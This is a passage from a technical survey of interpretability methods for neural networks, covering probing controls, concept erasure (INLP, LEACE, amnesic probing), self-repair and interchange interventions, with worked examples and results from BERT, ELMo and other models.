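On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, which would suggest that ELMo's word vectors encode arbitrary labels better than parts of speech. However, the real tags had the shorter code length. On layer 1, the accuracies differed by less than 6 points, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to encode. Code length was also less sensitive to the design of the probe. On layer 0, eight of ten designs were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags had the shorter code length in all ten.

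Another option is to measure a probe's accuracy and simplicity separately. *Pareto Probing* (2020) shows that a probe can do well on either one alone for uninteresting reasons, and treats probing as a trade-off between them. Description-length probes are still in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

A short code shows that a probe can easily learn a property from the activations. This is more relevant to understanding the model than accuracy is, since later layers also do a limited amount of computation. But later layers may not use the information, even when any probe could easily learn to extract it.

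### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that cannot help with the task they were trained on. The task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

The researchers kept only training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help distinguish implication from contradiction. This left about 70,000 of the 393,000 pairs. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an ordinary sample of the same size, in which tense varied. They then froze both sets of networks and trained probes to tell past from present on a separate collection of sentences. The words that signal tense in the test sentences did not occur in the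 probe's training sentences, so a probe could not score well by memorising them. The researchers repeated the experiment for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

The table gives probe accuracies, in percent, for a recurrent network that represents a sentence by averaging its activations over the words. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random initial word vectors, property varied | Random initial word vectors, property constant |
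|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Probe accuracy depended heavily on the source of the word vectors and almost not at all on whether the property could help with the task. Networks usually started from vectors pretrained on a large body of text, which already carried much of the information about tense and number. A researcher who probed only the finished network might have concluded that it had learned tense from the inference task.

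Accuracy stayed above chance even when the word vectors started out random. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because some sentences with the wrong tense or number probably stayed in the training data. The automatic method for sorting sentences agreed with the reference labels only 88% to 89% of the time.

An artificial task avoids this problem. The network received two strings of letters, each starting with a or b, and had to classify whether their first letters matched. A random half of the strings also contained the letter c at a random later position, so c was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect c well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units performed the task equally well but carried less information about c, which suggests that networks encode irrelevant properties partly because they have spare capacity.

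These experiments show that a property can be decodable even when the task does not require it. They do not quite show that the networks ignored the property. In the toy network, the constant h3 could not help distinguish plural from singular, but the output still depended on it. Removal experiments test such dependence directly.

### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results in which probes and several other interpretability methods give plausible findings on networks with random weights.

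Probes can succeed on a random network because it still turns different words into different vectors, and a probe can learn which of these vectors belong to "wonderful" and "dreadful". Hewitt and Liang included an untrained network that processed ELMo's word vectors with random weights. A linear probe tagged parts of speech from it with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer, but control-task selectivity was much lower for the untrained network, at 20.6 against 31.4. Voita and Titov ran a similar comparison on another corpus and found accuracies of 97.8% for ELMo's trained first layer and 95.7% for a random one. The variational code lengths were further apart, at 209 and 273 kbits. Code length did not always favour the trained layer, however. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random second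 layer than for the trained one, while the online code was shorter for the trained one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. A researcher computes the probe's score on the real network, then creates B random versions of the network and trains a new probe on each. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

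If none of 100 random networks matches the real network's score, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the real score.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks with B = 100:

- **Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT.** Probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. The gap did grow in the later layers.
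- **Parts of speech, in BERT.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and the advantage was much smaller than the advantage over guessing.
- **Latitude and longitude of places, in Pythia-160M, a small language model.** The vectors for the words in the place names already gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end of the network they were clearly ahead of the random ones.

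The sentiment result shows that above-chance probe accuracy was poor evidence that BERT had learned something about sentiment. It does not rule out that BERT had, because the experiment used only 1,000 sentences and reduced each one to a single averaged activation, so it could have missed a real difference.

The conclusions a comparison can support depend on what the researcher randomises. In the place-name experiment, the word vectors kept their trained values, so the test measured what the later layers added to them. Randomising the word vectors as well would have measured the effect of training as a whole. The paper also lists random rotations of the activations as a possible baseline. These would be useful for claims about single neurons, but a linear probe can rotate its weights to match, so its score would normally stay the same.

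### Properties that occur together

A probe can be more accurate on a network trained on real text than on any random network and still be detecting the wrong property. For example, a probe that seems to find grammatical categories in a model's activations may be detecting individual words instead, because many words nearly always have the same category. Random labels do not expose this, because they break the link between the activations and both properties.

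Sometimes it helps to measure how well the rival property alone separates the examples. *Excess Separability* (2026) probes for signs that a model has already seen a benchmark's questions by comparing two sets of questions. Because the sets may also differ in style or vocabulary, the method requires a comparison with the strongest classifier one can build from those surface differences, in addition to a control with random labels.

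Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, take a different approach and reverse the direction of the probe. Instead of predicting a property from the activations, their encoding probe predicts the activations from a list of properties, using linear regression. It works as follows:

1. Describe each word or sound by several groups of features, such as its meaning and its role in the sentence.
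2. Fit a regression that predicts the whole activation from all the features.
3. Compute the unexplained variance on held-out data, which is 0 if the prediction is perfect and 1 if it is no better than always predicting the average.
4. Leave out one group of features, fit the regression again, and see how much the unexplained variance rises.

The rise measures what the group contributes beyond all the others. If grammatical categories seemed to matter only because they correlate with particular words, leaving out the categories but keeping the words should make no difference.

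In BERT, leaving out either the grammatical features or the word features raised the unexplained variance, and leaving out the word features raised it more. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT's grammatical information is not just a by-product of word identity. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on how well the word features describe the words. If the fastText vectors they used miss some aspect of a word that its grammatical category reveals, the analysis will attribute the variance explained by that aspect to the category.

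In speech models, a probe can decode one feature more accurately than another even though that feature contributes less to the representation. In wav2vec2, a model trained on audio recordings, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer and the speech sound with 70.3%, averaged over classes. Yet leaving speech sounds out of the encoding probe increased the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker did, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the model mostly represents who is speaking. In a version of the model tuned to recognise speakers, the last layers represented almost only the speaker. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds there better than chance, although they contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

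Ranking different kinds of features this way is risky because the word features had 100 dimensions and the acoustic ones only 25. When the researchers compressed the word features to 25 dimensions, the contribution of those features to wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original size. The researchers consider comparisons of the same feature across models more reliable.

A property can also explain much of the variance in the activations without affecting behaviour. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, 10u and z, where u and z are independent and each is +1 or −1. An ordinary probe can recover both perfectly. In the encoding probe, u explains about 99% of the variance and z about 1%. But if the network's output is the sign of the second coordinate, its behaviour depends only on z.

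### What a low score shows

If a linear probe fails, the property may still be present in a form the probe cannot detect, as in the coin-flip network. It may also be in another layer or at another word, or the probe may have had too little training data, as with BERT in Turkish. *Excess Separability* treats a failed linear probe as weak evidence that the property is absent.

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeats one of its analyses with a nonlinear probe. In a transformer layer where the linear probe scored 56.0%, the nonlinear one scored 52.5%, so the low score was not due to the probe being linear. The paper's control probes, trained on shuffled labels, scored at chance. If nonlinear probes with plenty of data fail at every layer and position, the model is unlikely to make much use of the property, though it could still encode it in some unusual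 way.

This may be why Ravichander and colleagues write that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. They are interested in whether a model relies on a property, and a high probe score leaves that question open. A convincing failure to decode the property would answer it, because a network cannot rely on information that it does not have. Such a failure is hard to establish, and testing a single linear probe on a single layer is not enough.

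### What a well-controlled result licenses

The strongest conclusions from probing are comparative. For example, researchers have compared ELMo's representation of parts of speech with several baselines. In Voita and Titov's second experiment, the variational code for the part-of-speech labels needed 483 kbits with the word vectors alone, 273 kbits with a random layer and 209 kbits with ELMo's trained first layer. The random layer's mixing of context accounts for much of the reduction, and training accounts for the rest. Training therefore made parts of speech easier to read from this layer, and the 97.8% accuracy would not have been enough to show this without the baselines.

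A careful report of high probe accuracy names the layer, the type of probe and the baselines, and limits the claim to texts like those in the test set. According to Barez and colleagues, high control-task selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That seems too strong if it means the target property rather than one closely correlated with it, since random labels cannot distinguish the two. None of these controls changes an activation, so none can show that the model's output depends on the property.

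For some purposes, only decodability matters. Suppose a company wants to share a speech model's activations without revealing who was speaking. If a probe can identify the speakers on new recordings, anyone who trains such a probe can identify them too, whether or not the model uses that information. Decodability is also what matters when engineers feed a model's activations into another system. Ravichander and colleagues note that a probe can then give insight into what information is available to the second system, regardless of how it got there.

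## Evidence from removing a property: does behaviour suffer?

A representation is complete if removing it damages a behaviour that should depend on the property. Researchers tested this on single neurons in image classifiers before they had good ways to remove a property such as part of speech from a language model. Causing damage turned out to be easy, but it is much harder to tell why damage did or didn't occur.

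### Neurons that respond to one class

Some neurons in an image classifier are active mainly for one class of image, such as cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such neurons matter more than others. For each neuron they computed

class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. They then set each neuron to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose.

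In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation between a neuron's class selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. (This correlation is 1 if two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.) In a larger network trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. A neuron with a little information about every class scores low on the selectivity index, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information and got similar results.

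Ablating neurons one at a time can miss information that several neurons share. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that when *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) ablated many neurons together, class selectivity appeared to be beneficial. Their own solution was to control class selectivity during training. They minimised

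loss = cross-entropy − α × (average class selectivity)

so that a negative α discourages class-selective neurons and a positive α encourages them. In a network with 18 layers, reducing average class selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even at 0.12, the network was as accurate as the original. Encouraging class selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, down to about 25%.

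Class selectivity might have shifted from individual neurons to directions that combine many neurons, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most class-selective directions. Selectivity had fallen there too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. The exception makes sense because a network that classifies images correctly must represent the classes somewhere. The experiments show that individual neurons do not need to specialise in a class, but not that the network could work without representing class.

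These findings also may not apply to language models. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating others, and another in which ablating a well-known "sentiment neuron" had unclear effects. Timing may also matter. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that ablating class-selective neurons hurt image classifiers more in the first rounds of training than later.

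### Iterative nullspace projection

A property is often spread over many neurons, so removing it requires an edit to directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations, and call its weights w.
2. Multiply every activation by P = I − ww′/|w|², where I is the identity matrix and w′ is w written as a row. This subtracts the part of the activation that lies along w.
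3. Train a new probe on the edited activations.
4. Project out the new probe's direction as well, and repeat until no new probe beats guessing.

For example, let w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1). Then w·h = 10 and |w|² = 25, so Ph = (2, 1) − (10/25)(3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The old probe now computes w·Ph = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, as it will for every other projected activation. The method needs several rounds because other directions usually still predict the property. If the property has k > 2 labels, the probe has a direction for each label, and one round can remove up to k directions.

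Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word vectors that a linear classifier could sort perfectly into male-associated and female-associated words. After 35 rounds, the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 49.3%. That many rounds may be unnecessary, because *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) obtained comparable protection against linear classifiers by removing a single direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. This method, called mean projection, also disturbed the remaining information less.

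### LEACE and what it guarantees

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) relies on a theorem from the paper *LEACE* (2023) that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the activations have the same average for every class. Equal averages are enough because a linear probe's average output for a class is its output at the class average, and with a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the average loss is at least the loss of the average output. The probe therefore cannot do better than if every activation were replaced by its class average, and if those averages are identical, it can only make a constant guess.

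Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE makes the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. For a yes-or-no property, let μ be the average activation, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and δ the difference between the two class averages. Then LEACE replaces h with

r(h) = h − [δ′Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / δ′Σ⁻¹δ] δ

The fraction is a linear probe's estimate of how far h leans towards one class, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ from h. With k labels, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 directions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the tags slightly predictable.

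The guarantee covers convex losses, which do not include accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank examples informatively when the class averages are equal. Suppose that when z = +1, a coordinate is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, and that the signs are reversed when z = −1. Both averages are 0, so LEACE leaves the coordinate alone and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing from it. But the rule "a negative value means z = +1" is right 75% of the time, and a later layer could apply it. The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender made unreadable across many professions may still be readable among nurses alone.

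Erasing a property and then retraining the probe tests only whether the erasure worked. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) removed a direction that predicts whether a model's answer is correct. In five models, probe AUROC fell from 0.77–0.94 to about 0.5, which the paper describes as confirming that the direction is necessary. This shows that a linear probe needs the direction to detect correctness, but not whether removing it changes the models' answers. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) makes clear that, in its own erasure experiments, the models generated no responses after the erasure.

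### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, took the further step of running the rest of the model. They studied BERT-base, which predicts words from their context, and six grammatical and semantic properties. For each property, they used INLP to remove it from the final activations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. They added two controls:

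- **Random directions.** Remove equally many random directions. If this does as much damage, the result is no evidence that BERT uses the property.
- **Restored labels.** Attach the correct label to each edited activation and retrain the output step. If accuracy does not return, the edit removed more than the property. Elazar and colleagues call this a selectivity control, and it concerns intervention selectivity.

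In the version shown here, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at about 94%. All accuracies are in percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
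| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

A probe identified the start of a phrase more accurately than it identified grammatical dependencies, but removing phrase starts did not harm the model's behaviour. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of only 0.085 between probe accuracy and a property's importance to the model's behaviour, with a p-value of 0.871.

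That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because there are only six properties and the drops are hard to compare. BERT-base activations have 768 coordinates, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. If we count only the damage beyond what random removal causes, the correlation in the same data rises to about 0.58, which is still not statistically significant with six properties. The results for phrase boundaries are more convincing, because they show directly that an easily decoded property can be unnecessary at a given layer.

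Removing part of speech (12 tags) lowered BERT's accuracy at filling in hidden words from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". This is roughly what one would expect if the model had lost the information about which kind of word belongs in the gap.

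High probe accuracy at a layer did not always mean that removing the property there harmed the model's behaviour. With the words visible, probes could read the 12 tags from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing the tag information did the most damage at layer 11. *LEACE* repeated the experiment with its own eraser and also found the largest effect at layer 11.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the three experiments in which Elazar and colleagues had found the largest drops. The table gives BERT's word accuracy, in percent, with the words visible. Accuracy was 94.1% before removal.

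| What was removed | Dependency | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property, by INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| The property, by mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| As many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| The property, by LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

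INLP failed the random-direction control for two of the three properties. Removing each of those two had taken more than 760 projections, enough to destroy nearly everything in the activation. The two more precise methods did much less damage, but still clearly more than random removal did. Restoring the labels also brought accuracy back to nearly 97% for all three properties. The rerun therefore supports the claim that BERT uses part of speech and grammatical dependencies, but not the original estimates of how much it depends on them.

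### Traces that linear erasure leaves behind

Linear erasure removes only the information that a linear classifier can use. After INLP, a linear classifier could only guess gender from the word vectors, but a network with one hidden layer still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy. In the coin-flip network, LEACE would not change anything, because c and c·z each average 0 for both values of z. The output would stay perfect, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network does not use z.

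Later layers can also restore information removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. Those layers may have used remaining nonlinear traces or recomputed the part of speech from other information.

*LEACE* uses a procedure called concept scrubbing to keep later layers from restoring an erased property. The procedure erases the property at the first layer, runs the edited activations through to the next layer, fits a new eraser there, and repeats this through the last layer. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions at every layer left it at 0.69. Larger LLaMA models showed similar increases.

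Nonlinear traces of a property are harder to erase than linear ones. *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can erase them without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) finds that nonlinear probes can still recover concepts after earlier nonlinear erasure methods have been applied, and it protects against such probes better by using a different measure of dependence. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees that hold only under stated conditions on the data.

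These limits mostly weaken negative results. If behaviour does not suffer after a partial erasure, the model may be relying on the traces of the property that remain. Those traces do not undermine a positive result, where behaviour suffers because the model has lost some information about the property.

### Removing other properties by accident

Kumar, Tan and Sharma showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that INLP can damage a classifier that never used the property. This happens because a probe may give weight to other useful features even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

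A small example shows how this happens. Let an activation have two coordinates, m and g, and let the network output sign(m). It ignores g. A researcher wants to remove the sign of g, and the data consist of four equally common activations:

| Activation (m, g) | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
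| (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |

INLP trains a probe whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. A probe along the direction (0, 1) uses only g and is always right, but its nearest examples are only 1 away from the boundary. A probe along (1, 1) is also always right and has every example about 1.41 away, so INLP selects that direction. Projecting out (1, 1) moves the first two activations to the same point, so the network gives them the same output and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A second round removes the only remaining direction, and accuracy falls to 50%. Under amnesic probing, this loss of accuracy would count as evidence that the network used g.

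LEACE measures the activation along the same slanted direction but subtracts along the difference between the class averages, which here is the g axis. This leaves m unchanged, and the network's accuracy stays at 100%.

Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of damage in trained models. One of their classifiers judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and they used INLP to remove information about whether negation words such as "no" and "never" were present. They had trained the classifier only on examples with the same value of that property so that it would not use negation. INLP still reduced its accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. On an artificial dataset, stopping INLP early left the classifier more sensitive to the unwanted property than before.

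They recommend testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the property, since a sound method should not make it start using the property. LEACE would pass this test in the four-point example, but it cannot always avoid damaging other information. To meet its guarantee, it must leave no coordinate correlated with the label, so if m were correlated with the sign of g, LEACE would have to change m as well. A random-direction control would not reveal this damage, because a random direction rarely carries as much useful information as m does.

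Researchers can reduce the problem by balancing the data so that the property is not correlated with others the model needs. They can also check which abilities the erasure damages. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on a negation task from 59% to 45.7%. The erasures passed 8 of 11 tests of whether their effects were specific to the erased property.

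### Activations the model has never met

If projecting out a direction damages behaviour, the damage may come from giving later layers an unfamiliar input, as it may when zeroing a neuron. Multiplying by P sets w·h to zero, so if w·h normally lies between 8 and 12, the edit creates a value that does not normally occur. LEACE avoids this by moving activations towards their average.

Setting neurons to their average can do more damage than setting them to zero, as Morcos and colleagues found in an image classifier. This is probably because these neurons output exactly zero for many ordinary images, so zero was a normal value for them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats ablation as a dose that varies from input to input, since the same fixed value can be a small change on one text and an extreme one on another.

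Results from concept scrubbing suggest that unfamiliar activations can account for a good part of the damage. Scrubbing part-of-speech information raised the loss of Pythia-12B from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte. Predicting each token from its overall frequency, without using context, would give a loss of 2.66. Losing part of speech alone should not make a model worse than one that ignores context, so some of the increase probably comes from later layers handling inputs they were never trained on.

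For some properties, it is unclear what successful removal would look like. A patient can lack a symptom, but *LIBERTy* (2026) notes that properties such as gender and occupation switch between values and have no natural "absent" state. The paper therefore applies LEACE only to its disease-detection data. Erasing a person's gender from a text may produce something unlike any ordinary text, which is one reason to replace a property's value instead of deleting it.

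### Redundancy and self-repair

A model can lose a component it was using and still perform well, either because another component holds a copy, as in the network with output sign(h1 + h2), or because later components change what they do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. The effect appeared even in models trained without randomly switching off parts of the network, a practice that might teach a model to cope with damage.

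Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much a model compensates when a single attention head's output is replaced. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, excluding its effects through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and replacing its output with one from an unrelated text lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair is about 0.3.

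"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that, for many attention heads, later components compensated when the head was ablated. This self-repair also appeared in other models. It was usually partial and varied a great deal from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and gave the correct token a higher score than before the ablation.

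Part of this compensation is a side effect of rescaling. Before computing its scores, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If the original score is 10 and the divisor falls by about 2%, rescaling alone adds roughly 0.2. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to rescaling.

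Other compensation comes from components that normally lower a prediction's score. Some MLP neurons cancel part of what earlier components wrote, and they cancel less when those components write less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary sentences. After researchers ablated the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output, two heads that usually lower that name's score accounted for 39% of the self-repair. These two heads had been counteracting the ablated heads rather than holding a spare copy of the name, so the change in the output understated how much the ablated heads had contributed.

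Researchers can look for hidden dependence by ablating several components together or by holding later components at their normal values so that they cannot compensate.

### Removal studies on newer models

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) trained a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. It then compared features that mattered to both the probe and the model's true-or-false answer with features that mattered mainly to the probe. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating equally large sets of probe-only features flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's output the most. A direction that works well for detecting truth can therefore be largely different from the features that drive the model's answer.

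*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a sharper separation between probe and output features in Llama-3.2-1B. Ablating features that contributed only to a probe flipped none of the model's top predictions for any of four concepts. Ablating features that contributed only to the output flipped all of them and left the probe's score almost unchanged. The researchers had selected these output features for their contribution to the prediction, so those flips were expected. It is more informative that ablating the probe's features caused no flips, although a top prediction can stay the same while its probability falls.

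*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) trained a probe on Minerva-7B that distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy at the best layer. Ablating the probe's direction changed the model's output in only three cases, the same number as ablating the direction of an unrelated token. High accuracy also may not show at which layer an intervention will work best. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B separated two kinds of task perfectly at all 32 layers because the tasks used different words, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

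Very small transformers show the same gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained two-layer models on nested brackets. Probes could decode how deeply a bracket was nested, but ablating the corresponding directions had almost no effect on performance. Performance collapsed when attention to the most recent unclosed bracket was blocked.

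Removing some directions does change behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction associated with a behaviour it calls derailing. Ablating it reduced the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 in a repeat on the other half of the data. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed responses, respectively. The random ablation still changed the wording of most responses, so it was a real intervention, but it barely affected derailing.

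Several of these negative results come from removing only one direction or a small set of features, so the property may survive elsewhere in the activation. *Refit the Probe* therefore argues that ablating a single direction does not test whether a model needs a property. Training a new probe after the ablation can show whether the property is still readable. The paper also found that ablating the probe directions did more damage than ablating any of 200 random directions with similar variance in the activations. In one case with a pretrained model, the ablation affected behaviour even though it did not erase the property.

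### What damage and its absence establish

If nullifying a representation damages the behaviour, the representation is complete for that behaviour, whatever it contains. Showing that the model uses a particular property also requires ruling out correlated properties and unfamiliar activations as causes of the damage. The evidence that BERT uses part of speech is fairly strong, because removing it with precise erasers did more damage than random removal, and the damage fell mainly on function words. The size of the effect is much less certain. Removing the 45 tags lowered word accuracy by 82 percentage points with the original INLP edit, 29 with mean projection and 23 with LEACE.

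If removing a property doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model did not need that information for that behaviour, on those texts and at that point in the computation. It may still have used the information earlier, or it may normally use it but compensate when it is removed. For example, removing phrase boundaries from BERT's final activations lowered its accuracy at filling in hidden words by less than two points. But when they were removed from earlier layers, accuracy fell most around layers 5 to 7, which suggests that BERT had largely finished using them by the final layer.

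## Evidence from replacing a property's value: interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Deleting a property from a model's activations can show that the model does worse without it. Replacing the property's value is a stronger test, because the researcher can predict what the model should output instead. Suppose a direction in BERT's activations encodes the subject's grammatical number. Deleting that direction should make BERT worse at choosing between "is" and "are", but a side effect of the deletion could also do this. Changing the value from singular to plural should make BERT switch from "is" to "are". General damage is less likely to produce the predicted output, especially in tasks with many possible outputs.

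### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three digits x, y and z. A person might first compute S = x + y and then output S + z. To test whether the network does the same, a researcher picks a location that might hold S and performs an interchange intervention, another name for activation patching:

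1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save the activation at the chosen location. If the hypothesis is right, this activation stands for S = 9.
3. Run the network on the base input again, with the saved activation in place of the original one.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives when S is 9 and z is still 3, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

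The correct answer is 6 for the base input and 15 for the source input, so a network that outputs 12 has combined the source's x + y with the base's z.

A network can fail this test even when a probe can decode x + y perfectly. Geiger, Lu and colleagues describe a network that computes three internal values, g1 = x + y, g2 = x + y + z and g3 = z, and outputs g2. Replacing g1 with its value from the source input leaves the output at 6, because the network doesn't use g1 to compute the output.

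A value can be both selective and complete and still fail the swap test, as g2 does. It is selective for x + y because a probe on g2 predicts x + y better than guessing, since a large total usually comes with a large x + y. It is also complete for addition, because zeroing it makes every output 0. But swapping in the source's g2 gives 15 instead of 12. The network adds all three numbers in one step, and g2 does not play the role of S. If the output were g1 + g3, g1 would pass the swap test.

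| Network's output | Value swapped | Probe for x + y | Output after the swap (12 predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| g2 | g1 | Perfect | 6 |
| g2 | g2 | Better than guessing | 15 |
| g1 + g3 | g1 | Perfect | 12 |

### When an algorithm describes a network

Roughly, a simpler algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when it correctly predicts what happens inside the network and at its output, both in normal operation and after matching interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise definition.

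They treat the network L and the algorithm H as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from the others. An alignment assigns each variable X of the algorithm a group Π_X of the network's variables and a function π_X that translates the values of that group into a value of X. The groups cannot overlap, and some network variables may belong to none of them.

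These functions combine into a map τ, which translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and a map ω, which translates interventions. H is a constructive abstraction of L under the alignment if

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω can translate. Here L_i is the network with the intervention i in force, and Solve gives the values that all the variables then take. On the left, we intervene on the network and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so the equation covers ordinary runs too.

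The inputs determine how π_S translates activations. If the network's activation at the chosen location is v when the input is (4, 5, 6), then π_S translates v as 9, because S is 9 for that input. Activations that no input produces have no translation. If two inputs gave the same activation but different values of S, π_S could not translate that activation and the abstraction would fail. An exact abstraction therefore requires the activation to determine S, so some probe could read S from it, although perhaps not a simple one.

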